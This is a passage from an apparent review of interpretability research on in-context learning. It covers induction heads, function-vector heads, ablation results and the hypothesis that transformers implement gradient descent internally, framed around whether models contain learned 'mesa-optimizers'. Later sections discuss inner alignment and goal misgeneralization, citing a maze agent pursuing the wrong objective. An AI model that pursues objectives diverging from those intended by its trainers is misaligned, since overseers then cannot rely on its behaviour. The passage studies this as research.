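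Saldaña Ulloa also removed the MLP block from the same layer as the head, which did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, in-context learning fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. This doesn't show that the MLP does the copying, because an MLP block is far larger than one head and later layers may depend on it for many purposes. A large drop after removing a component is therefore not enough to identify it as the mechanism.

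*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) suggests why the GPT-2 results were weak. Removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models eliminated 3.6% to 63.7% of the benefit they got from repeated random text. The smallest effects were in GPT-2 large (3.6%) and GPT-2 medium (4.7%). The paper interprets these small effects as compensation, in which other heads take over the work of the missing ones.

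In four other models, removing only the five heads mattered, and so did removing only the rest of a larger group of heads associated with induction. The two effects added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. This can happen when heads form a chain, because removing either of two linked heads destroys the whole benefit, and the two losses then add up to 200% of it. Backup heads make a head look less important than it is, while in a chain the same benefit is counted for several heads. A researcher therefore cannot treat the effect of an ablation as a head's share of in-context learning in either case.

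### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt asked whether induction heads are the right heads to remove. Two other teams, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, had found that a language model forms a compact representation, called a function vector, of the task shown in its prompt. Certain attention heads produce this vector and carry it to where the model makes its prediction.

To find these heads, a researcher starts with a prompt that contains, for example, countries and their capitals, and shuffles the capitals so that the examples no longer show the task. The researcher then replaces one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task:

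function-vector score = (probability of the correct answer with the replaced output) − (probability without it)

A high score means the head's average output contains enough information about the task to make up for some of what shuffling destroyed. When Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the network, every model except Pythia 2.8B recovered most of its accuracy on shuffled prompts.

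In Demski's terms, this looks like locating a task. One vector can indicate which ability to use, but it seems unlikely to hold a complete procedure that the model did not already have.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove some of the function-vector heads that carry the task, and a control that removes random heads would not reveal this.

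To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt repeated each ablation while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten worked examples per prompt. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but in models with more than a billion parameters this difference largely disappeared when they spared the top function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had about the same effect.

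Part of the effect that Crosbie and Shutova found could therefore come from heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. Their blocking experiment doesn't rule this out, since it blocked attention to the answers in the examples, among other things, and function-vector heads may also need that attention. But Yin and Steinhardt's method, which spares the heads that score highly on both measures, would miss the effect of matching on few-shot learning if it works mainly through those heads.

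The two kinds of head are also related in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may be a step toward learning the more complex mechanism. These heads might instead keep performing both functions, with their induction scores falling only because they divide their attention between more tasks. As evidence against this explanation, Yin and Steinhardt note that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy.

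In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish induction heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or other units of meaning. Models use the second kind in tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly, so reproducing a meaning doesn't depend on the mechanism that reproduces the exact words. Feucht and colleagues argue that the meaning-copying heads may be more broadly relevant to in-context learning.

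### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured how each ablation affected the in-context learning score. Ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, ablating either kind had little more effect than ablating random heads.

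*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeats these ablations on three models of about 3 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first is an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second is "grown" from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of its layers during training. The third is "looped" and applies one block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the in-context learning score more.

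Removing larger fractions of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model came from duplicating two heads that had formed before the first layers were copied. How a model is built therefore partly determines how much it depends on induction heads.

The same paper shows how the damage varies with a token's position. Removing 9% of the function-vector heads raises the loss early in the text, after the first few tokens, and the increase then stays roughly level. Removing 9% of the induction heads does little harm at first, but the harm grows as the context gets longer. In the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one, it eventually exceeds the harm from removing function-vector heads.

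Because the score is the difference in loss between two token positions, it can make induction heads look more important even when removing them raises the loss less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing function-vector heads adds 0.30 nats to the loss at the 50th token and 0.32 at the 500th, while removing induction heads adds 0.05 and 0.20. Removing function-vector heads raises the loss more at both positions, but the score falls by only 0.02 nats, compared with 0.15 when induction heads are removed.

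### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead of removing heads from a finished model. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the context, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss, so predicting it correctly did not lower the loss. They call the method Hapax, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. They trained a one-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained normally.

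After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model was 93.7% accurate at repeating random sequences, and the Hapax model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, reached 93.5%, so the loss of copying came from which tokens were excluded, not how many. Prefix-matching scores rose above 80% at some point in training for 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads, but for only one head in the Hapax model. Six of the Hapax model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads made the token they attended to *less* likely.

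Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks, such as naming a capital, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the prompt. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 19.5% for the Hapax model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear in the examples by chance. When they excluded examples that shared the correct answer, the Hapax model reached 22.1% and the ordinary model only 15.1%. The ordinary model had evidently been getting some answers by copying. The Hapax model's lead may not mean that it learns tasks better, since a model that avoids repetition is also less likely to copy a wrong answer from the prompt.

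In this stricter test, the ability appeared at about the same time in both models, even though the Hapax model had no phase change. Function-vector heads also developed in the Hapax model and remained important for few-shot tasks. This is evidence against the idea that a model must form induction heads abruptly before it can form function-vector heads. It doesn't show that a model can do without induction, because some copying remained and one strong prefix-matching head might be enough for function-vector heads to develop. Accuracy was also low, with the Hapax model scoring 6.1% on translation and the ordinary model 4.3%. The main comparison used one training run per model, but additional runs and a larger, 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

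The in-context learning score was misleading for the Hapax model, because it got worse during training while the model's few-shot abilities were developing. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump and was statistically indistinguishable from the Hapax model. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore appears to reflect copying rather than in-context learning in general.

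### Where the majority claim stands

In 2022, researchers hypothesized that induction heads might be "the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers. The claim holds for small attention-only models, because the ablations agree with what researchers can read from the weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still limits its statement about causation to models of this kind. It adds that retrieving tokens by matching repeated sequences also applies to larger models.

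If in-context learning means falling loss, the claim is plausible for large models too, but less remarkable than it seemed in 2022. Induction heads contribute to the fall in loss after the 50th token, but much of that fall comes from tokens that copying can predict, so the score mostly measures the kind of prediction that induction heads are good at. None of these experiments establishes how much of the fall induction heads cause in a large model, and backup heads and chains of heads would make any such figure hard to interpret.

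The share may also change during training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracks the heads in OLMo-2-7B that favor an answer copied from the context. The heads' direct contribution to the model's output scores peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion training tokens and fell below 0.10 by 336 billion. But silencing copying heads had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens as after 168 billion, so they may have come to act mostly through later layers.

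If in-context learning means few-shot learning, the majority claim is no longer defensible as a general statement about models with more than about a billion parameters. Induction heads matter when the prompt contains the possible answers, as in Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks, but function-vector heads matter more when the model has to infer the task and supply its own answer.

This limits what we can conclude about learned optimizers from the copying circuit. Its weights show a lookup with no search or objective, but the circuit performs only part of in-context learning. Researchers identified function-vector heads by their effects, and an ablation shows that a model needs a head without showing what the head computes. The function vector represents which task to do, which is different from an objective that ranks possible answers. Removing heads cannot show how the model gets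 from the worked examples to that vector, or whether it compares alternatives on the way.

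## In-context learning as gradient descent built from attention

Some researchers worked out attention weights that would carry out gradient descent, a known learning algorithm, and then checked whether small transformers learned similar weights. Gradient descent counts as an optimizer under the 2019 definition, so if language models learn from context in this way, they may contain learned optimizers.

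The simplest construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which first appeared in December 2022.

### One gradient step as a sum over examples

Suppose a prompt contains N examples, each an input x_i with its label y_i, followed by a test input x_test whose label the model has to predict. An ordinary program could fit a linear model, ŷ = Wx, by gradient descent on the squared error:

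L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

One step with learning rate η changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ_i (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

If W starts at zero, the term W x_i disappears, and the prediction after one step is

ŷ = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_test)

A linear attention head, which skips the softmax, can compute this sum if each position holds both an input and its label. The query and key matrices select the inputs, so the score between the test position and example i is x_i · x_test. The value matrix selects the label y_i, and the output matrix multiplies the total by η/N.

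For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope of the loss at W = 0 is −5, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives W = 5η. The prediction for the test input 3 is then 15η. The attention head computes scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, multiplies each by its label, and scales the sum by η/2. The result is (η/2)(3 × 2 + 6 × 4), which is also 15η. The labels are twice the inputs, so the correct prediction is 6, and both methods give this when η = 0.4.

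The same learning rate can be badly wrong for other examples. The pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8) follow the same rule, but one step with η = 0.4 gives W = 8 and a prediction of 24. The head can't correct this, because η is part of its weights.

To take several steps, a model needs several layers, but it has nowhere obvious to store the updated W. Von Oswald and colleagues solve this by changing the labels instead. Adding ΔW to the weights affects the loss in the same way as subtracting ΔW x_i from each label:

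‖(W + ΔW) x_i − y_i‖² = ‖W x_i − (y_i − ΔW x_i)‖²

In their construction, the layer updates every position at once, so it also subtracts the linear model's current prediction from each label. The next layer repeats the calculation on the remainders. With η = 0.1, the first layer predicts 1.5 in the example above and reduces the labels from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. The second layer adds (0.1/2)(3 × 1.5 + 6 × 3) = 1.125, for a total of 2.625. Two steps of ordinary gradient descent give W = 0.875 and therefore the same prediction, 0.875 × 3 = 2.625.

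Akyürek and colleagues, who found small linear models inside similar networks, published another construction at about the same time. It uses several layers, including MLPs, to perform a single gradient step. Von Oswald's group considered it unclear whether training would find the weights for this construction.

### The same sum as a copying rule

The formula also works for tokens if each one is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. Let each x_i be a token in the text and y_i the token after it. The dot product x_i · x_test is then 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, so the sum keeps only the pairs where x_i matches x_test.

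The sequence A B C D A B contains five adjacent pairs: AB, BC, CD, DA and AB. The test input is the last B. Only the pair BC starts with B, so the output is η/5 times the vector for C. The head has matched the last B to the earlier one and raised the score of the token that followed it, as an induction head does.

We can also describe the same arithmetic as gradient descent. W is then a table of how strongly each token predicts each other token. Its entries start at zero, and one step of gradient descent adds η/5 to a pair's entry each time that pair occurs. Looking up B in this table gives η/5 for C. So it is correct to call the circuit either a copying rule or a step of optimization.

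A real induction head uses softmax, which makes its attention weights add up to 1. Suppose C has followed B twice and D has followed it once. A head that matches sharply will give two thirds of its output to C and one third to D. This average is also the prediction that minimizes the squared error over the three cases, so the head computes in one lookup what gradient descent would approach over many steps. That is not a good reason to think the head is searching for a minimum, because the mean of any list of numbers minimizes the total squared distance to them, and a program can compute it without a search by adding the numbers and dividing.

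Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of in-context learning by gradient descent. Their evidence comes from a two-layer model that received inputs and labels at separate positions, as a language model would. Its loss fell to the level of one gradient step, not two. Just before the fall, the first layer's output at each position came to depend on the neighboring position but not on others. They concluded that the first layer combines each label with its input, and the second layer takes the gradient step. The first layer's job resembles that of the previous-token head in the induction circuit. They used softmax attention in that layer because they could not train the model with linear attention there.

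### What the trained models learned

In most of their experiments, von Oswald's group trained models on regression problems with ten examples, each with an input of ten numbers between −1 and 1. Every problem had its own randomly chosen linear rule, and no problem appeared twice in training.

A single linear attention layer learned almost exactly the constructed weights. Its loss settled at about 0.2, the same as that of one gradient step with the best learning rate, since a single step doesn't fully solve such a problem. The layer's predictions on 10,000 new problems were also nearly identical to those of the gradient step. When the researchers rescaled the learned weights and averaged them with the constructed ones, the loss did not change. The layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way on inputs from outside the training range, as expected if both use a fixed learning rate.

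A later proof makes this match less surprising. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the claim in its title for one layer of linear attention. If such a layer can do no better than a gradient step, good training should lead it to one, and the match is little evidence of what a less restricted network would learn. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, asked whether training arrives at such algorithms or whether they exist only as hand-made constructions. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that the best weights for a linear transformer implement a preconditioned gradient step, which rescales the gradient before applying it.

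Models closer to ordinary transformers matched plain gradient descent less well:

| Model | Closest algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | One step of gradient descent | Near-perfect match, including the weights |
| One linear layer applied twice | Two steps of a modified algorithm, GD++ | Better than plain gradient descent; near-perfect match with GD++ |
| Five different linear layers | Five steps of GD++, with separate settings for each | Near-perfect match in predictions, but averaging the weights raised the loss |
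| One layer with one softmax head | One step of gradient descent | Worse performance and a poor match |
| One layer with two softmax heads | One step of gradient descent | Much closer, but still worse performance |

GD++ changes the inputs as well as the labels. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, because the learning rate must be small enough for the direction with the most variation, which slows progress in the other. GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. One such change turns the curvature of the loss in a given direction from λ into λ(1 − γλ)², where γ is an adjustable number. With γ = 0.1, curvatures of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, so a single learning rate works much better for both.

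Softmax attention matches gradient descent less closely because it exponentiates the scores. For small scores, e^s is roughly 1 + s, so a softmax head computes roughly the required sum plus an unwanted constant. A second head can subtract the constant, and the learned weights of the two heads did cancel in this way. Layer normalization, which rescales the stream in standard transformers, also made the match worse.

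MLP layers let the method fit curves as well as straight lines. Von Oswald's group trained a model to continue sine waves of varying amplitude and phase from ten points. The MLP transformed the points, and an attention layer then fitted a linear model to the transformed values. The model's predictions were very similar to those of a network whose last layer was updated by one explicit step of gradient descent.

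### From regression to next-token prediction

These models were trained only on regression, whereas language models are trained to predict the next token. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest sequences, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. Each sequence had its own matrix, so the model had to infer it from the earlier vectors.

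The researchers proposed that the model does so by reducing the squared error

L_t(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖s_(t′+1) − Φ s_t′‖²

where s_t′ is the item at position t′, Φ is the model's current estimate of the matrix, and the sum covers every adjacent pair seen so far. They called the mechanism a mesa-optimizer and cited Hubinger and colleagues for the term. They used it because training produces the mechanism, while nothing in the architecture requires it.

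As predicted, the first layer learned to combine each item with the one before it. A single linear layer then took one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer linear model, the researchers could describe each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 weights and lose almost no performance, although the resulting formula was hard to interpret. Standard transformers with softmax and MLP layers also behaved as the theory predicts. As the context grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer models fell in nearly the same way as those of a hand-built algorithm run for three and seven steps, respectively. The similarity is more convincing because the researchers had tuned that algorithm for its own performance, not for agreement with the transformers, but different algorithms can still have the same error curve.

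The follow-up also compares these models with induction heads and places the two at "opposite extremes" in how they use attention. An induction head relies on the softmax to pick out the best match. In the trained models, replacing any softmax layer after the first with a linear one barely changed performance, as long as the items had enough dimensions.

In the earlier example, a softmax head that has seen the number pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) outputs a weighted average of 2 and 4, so it can never answer 6 for an input of 3. Linear regression can, because it extends the line beyond the examples. Averaging over similar cases also gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, because close matches become rare. With one-hot tokens, the difference disappears because inputs either match or don't, so there is no line to extend. The earlier suggestion that induction heads are a special case of gradient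 descent is therefore compatible with the later contrast, but the special case leaves out regression's ability to go beyond the examples.

Although the models had trained only on sequences, they could also solve new regression problems in the prompt. They did so imperfectly because the first layer combined every adjacent pair. In the prompt x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, it treated y₁ and x₂ as an example too, so ten real examples came with nine false ones. The loss sometimes rose over the first few examples before it fell, as other researchers had seen in language models. Inserting a specially trained token between examples improved the results considerably.

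### Whether a fixed objective is enough

The first paper soon prompted a claim about AI safety. A forum summary, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes the commenter davidad, who considered the paper "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". It also quotes a reply by nostalgebraist, who thought calling these models optimizers was vacuous.

According to nostalgebraist, an optimizer must be able to take a different objective. Without that requirement, every program would count as an optimizer, since one can always invent a function that is highest when the program does what it already does. The toy transformers carry out the specific calculation for gradient descent on squared error and contain no general procedure that could be given another loss.

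Changing the loss from squared to absolute error illustrates the objection. The labels would then affect the gradient only through whether each prediction is too high or too low. Starting from zero, the labels 2 and 4 would count equally, and the first step would predict (η/2)(3 + 6) = 4.5η instead of 15η. This change would require a different circuit, because no setting of a linear head's weights turns both 2 and 4 into +1.

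The 2019 definition does not mention changing objectives, but it requires an objective that is explicitly represented. The earlier example of a program that compares slopes by their squared error meets this requirement, but the single linear head does not compute the squared error. Its weights contain the result of differentiating the loss, which a mathematician could have worked out in advance. Nostalgebraist's objection therefore seems right for one layer that starts from zero.

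This argument is less decisive when the network has several layers. Each layer after the first works from the errors that remain, so the network represents how far its current model is from fitting the examples. There may also be no sharp boundary between optimizers and other circuits. A circuit that could switch between three kinds of error, depending on the prompt, would more plausibly count as an optimizer than one that could use only squared error, though it still couldn't accept an arbitrary objective.

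### What number pairs can say about GPT

Another objection is that the toy results are correct but don't explain language models. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a 2023 forum post by an engineer called Blaine, compares two kinds of prompt. One contains questions about the capitals of France, England and Spain, each with its answer, and ends with the same question about Germany. The other is a list of number pairs like those von Oswald's group used.

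GPT has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The examples show that the text is a quiz with truthful answers and not, say, a list of questions. In Demski's terms, they help GPT locate a task. In the regression problems, by contrast, the prompt contains all the data and makes the question unambiguous, and the model has trained on problems of exactly this form. It is also unclear how a question about capitals could become a problem that gradient descent can solve, which Blaine had most wanted the paper to explain.

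Blaine was also wary of how much depended on linearity. One gradient step for a linear model is a linear operation, so it is hardly surprising that a linear attention layer can represent it, though Blaine credited the researchers with showing that training finds it. In the deeper and softmax models, the measured similarity to plain gradient descent was below 1, the value for identical algorithms. GD++ fitted better, but it had extra parameters that the researchers could adjust.

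The follow-up answers some of Blaine's objections. Its models learned from next-token prediction rather than explicit training on regression. It also replaces GD++ with an algorithm derived from a standard way of approximating a matrix inverse, which makes the modification look less arbitrary. But its sequences contain no words or stored facts. The point about capitals remains the strongest of Blaine's objections, because later work on function vectors suggests that few-shot prompts often work by indicating a task the model already knows.

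### The dispute over meta-gradients

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim directly about pretrained language models. They left out the softmax and split the output of an attention head into two parts, one from the examples in the prompt and one from the rest of the text. For a query vector q, this gives

output ≈ (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q

Here W_ZSL is what the head would do without examples ("zero-shot learning"), and ΔW_ICL is a sum of products of values and keys from the examples. A gradient update to a linear layer has the same form, with error signals in place of values and inputs in place of keys. Dai and colleagues therefore called the values "meta-gradients" and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, meaning further training on the examples.

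The algebra is correct, but it applies to any linear attention head, whatever its weights. An update is a gradient only if the error signals come from the slope of some loss, and the derivation does not identify such a loss. The case for in-context learning as gradient descent therefore depends on the experiments.

These used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification tasks. The researchers gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. In-context learning got right more than 85% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction.)

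The first result is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because in-context learning was often much more accurate than fine-tuning. A method that gets nearly every answer right will also get most of the other method's correct answers right, whether or not they work the same way. On one sentiment test, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt.

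*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in the second result. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to the same length before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Deutch and colleagues proved that two large random changes can score 0.25 this way, more than either model's average. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell to 0.10.

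They also ran the comparison on models with random weights, which can't learn from context. On five tasks, these models scored about as high as the trained model on the measure of changes in attention outputs. A second measure, of changes in where heads attend, was more favorable to the hypothesis, since the trained model scored higher than the fully untrained one on three of the five tasks.

Deutch and colleagues pointed out a more basic problem, which they call layer causality. During fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on gradients from all the layers after it, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the output of earlier layers. They designed a version of gradient descent that respects this limit by giving every layer its own prediction and loss. This version resembled in-context learning more closely on most tasks, but the average similarity was still only 0.17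 for attention outputs and 0.34 for attention patterns.

These results count against the idea that a prompt fine-tunes the whole model, but not against von Oswald's construction, in which gradient descent adjusts a small linear model represented in the activations and each layer needs only what earlier layers have computed.

### Tests on pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested both ideas on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They distinguished the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent from the claim that ordinary language-model training produces such weights. The constructions prove the first claim, but Shen and colleagues argued that researchers had often treated that proof as evidence for the second.

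Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. In one test, Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities changed. LLaMA's in-context predictions changed far more than its predictions after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used versions of gradient descent that depend on order.

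Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after fine-tuning with those after in-context learning. They fine-tuned the whole model, and separately only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, where earlier work suggested an inner model might be. In every case, the overlap was smaller than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed many more examples, reaching 42% accuracy on the news task with eight and 69% with 512. They suggested that LLaMA may use the prompt to recognize the task and then rely on what it learned in pretraining.

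Their argument about sparsity is weaker. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero in von Oswald's construction, while few of LLaMA's real entries are close to zero. But a model can represent inputs along any directions in its residual stream, and rotating those directions fills the matrices with non-zero numbers without changing the computation. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match.

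The test of example order is stronger, but it rules out only an exact equivalence. A model that also learns from false pairs, as in the next-token experiments, would depend on order too, because reordering the examples changes which label comes before which input. Shen and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not test every part of the network that might contain an inner model, and concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

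### The hypothesis in 2026

Later research suggests that "gradient descent" is too specific a description even for toy models. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek's group had already found that only small transformers behaved like gradient descent on linear regression, while larger ones behaved more like ordinary least squares, which gives the best-fitting line directly. GD++ was an early sign that transformers use higher-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) cites further evidence of this from 2024.

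*The Alchemy of Thought* reports experiments in which in-context learning behaves similarly to both gradient descent and nearest-neighbor classifiers trained on the same examples. The copying circuit resembles a nearest-neighbor method, so if both descriptions fit, behavior alone isn't enough to tell which mechanism a model uses.

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied a task somewhat closer to language. Each token depends on one of the last m tokens, but the model isn't told which one. A fixed table, which the model can store in its weights, gives the probability that one token leads to another. How often each of the m positions matters varies between sequences, so the model has to infer these frequencies from the context.

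They constructed a three-layer transformer that does this in one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent suited to quantities that are positive and add up to 1. For each token in the text, the first layer divides credit among the earlier tokens according to how well each one explains it. If the table gives C a probability of 0.6 after the previous token and 0.2 after the one before that, the two positions get 75% and 25% of the credit. The second layer averages each position's credit over the sequence. The third layer turns the averages into attention weights with a softmax. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, and the softmax multiplies them by 5, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

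Transformers trained from scratch closely matched this construction in their attention patterns and predictions, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. D'Angelo and Flammarion also proved that the one-step method approximates the best possible statistical estimate. So this circuit, too, can be accurately described both as taking an optimization step and as adding up evidence.

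The broad hypothesis that a transformer's layers improve an internal model step by step is well supported for small transformers on synthetic tasks. It remains unproven for pretrained language models, where the evidence is mostly comparisons between outputs. These comparisons can't distinguish gradient descent from other methods that learn equally well. A convincing test would require finding the internal model in a language model's activations, editing it, and showing that the predictions change as the hypothesis implies.

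### What the inner objective covers

The toy models clearly adapt to context, but whether they search is harder to decide than it was for the copying circuit. A single layer applies a fixed formula and considers no alternatives. Several layers produce a series of improving models, each computed from the errors of the last. Like ordinary gradient descent, they do not compare finished candidates and keep the best one. But Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, and by that standard the deeper toy models search too.

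The objective is the squared error on the example pairs in the context. The network represents this objective only partly, through the remaining error on each example, and can't replace squared error with another measure of error. But the prompt supplies the labels, so the same circuit will fit whatever relationship the examples contain, including a false one.

The false pairs in the follow-up are also a small, harmless example of the problem that Hubinger and colleagues called inner alignment. Training on sequences gave the models an objective that covers every adjacent pair, which was right for sequences. The models kept optimizing this objective on regression prompts, where half the pairs were meaningless. Their ability to learn carried over to the new task, but their objective no longer fitted it, as with the maze agent that headed for red objects.

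Unlike that agent, these models have no goal about the world. Their objective measures the fit to data already in the context and has no term for what happens after the prediction. An inner regression could still concern the world indirectly. If a prompt listed past actions and their rewards, the same circuit could predict the reward for a new action. To become an agent, the network would also have to compare the predicted rewards of several actions and choose its output accordingly, which the gradient descent construction does not do.

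## Abstract matching, planning and reward signals found in large models

Averages over many tokens show little about what any one head computes, so Olsson and colleagues also looked closely at three heads in their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Later researchers have examined components of other large models, and some of what they found is closer to agency than copying is.

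### Three heads in the 2022 model

All three heads met the behavioral definition of an induction head on repeated random tokens, but they did different things on meaningful text.

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Template matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

(The paper places the template-matching head in layer 8 in its table of scores and in layer 26 in its text.)

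In the opening of Harry Potter, the literal copying head attended to earlier uses of names and phrases such as "a small son", and predicted that they would continue as they had before.

The researchers showed the translation head one sentence in English, French and German. As the model read a later version, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that matched the meaning of the word that should come next. Its attention moved through the earlier sentence roughly in order and jumped where the word order differed. The head did not always raise the score of the correct translation directly, and the researchers guessed that later layers process its output further. Its low copying score fits this guess, because a translation is usually a different token from the one the head attends to.

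The text for the template-matching head consisted of labeled two-word lines. A month and an animal had the label 0, a month and a fruit 1, a color and an animal 2, and a color and a fruit 3. At "January bird:", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the right label, rather than to "grey bird", which repeats a word but has the wrong label. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to the correct positions.

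This is well above chance. If the four templates are equally common and the head attends only to earlier labels, it would put 25% of its attention on the correct ones by spreading it evenly, and 50% by matching only one of the two categories.

But 65% doesn't require a new kind of mechanism. In the partial-matching circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues analyzed, a position with m matches gets a weight of e^(βm). Suppose m counts matching categories instead of matching tokens. A quarter of the earlier lines match in both categories, half in one and a quarter in neither, so the correct lines get a share of

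e^(2β) / (e^(2β) + 2e^β + 1)

With β = 1.4, this is 64%. An ordinary induction circuit could therefore behave like the template-matching head if earlier layers supplied it with categories. Olsson and colleagues could not trace this head's circuit to check whether it works this way.

### The fuzzy rule

Olsson and colleagues described all three heads with a looser version of the copying rule:

[A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B]

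Here A\* resembles A, and B\* resembles B, in some representation inside the model. Literal copying is the special case where A\* is identical to A and B\* is identical to B.

Researchers have offered two explanations for why one head would both copy literally and match abstractly. The head might run a general matching algorithm that amounts to copying when the text repeats exactly. Or it might copy literally when it reads token embeddings and match more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French equivalent may have similar representations.

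*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* rates this evidence as only "plausibility" for the claims that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models and that they account for most of it. The evidence consists of a few anecdotal examples without ablations, and the paper does not establish how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

The examples reveal a limit of the behavioral definition. Testing a head on random tokens shows that it can copy, but not whether it does anything else.

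### Copying a meaning

Feucht and colleagues, who distinguished heads that copy tokens from heads that copy meanings, have since given better evidence for part of the fuzzy rule. They found the meaning-copying heads using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". In a prompt where the word had appeared once and was about to appear again, they recorded one head's output just before the second appearance and transplanted it into a prompt without the first appearance. They then measured whether this made "ax" more likely after "w". A head that makes a token two steps ahead more likely is probably carrying the whole word.

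In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, these concept heads overlapped little with token-copying heads. The two kinds also attended to different tokens. When "windowpane" was about to recur, token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B attended to its first token, "window", while concept heads attended to its last, "ane". Earlier studies had found that models tend to store the meaning of a long word at its last token.

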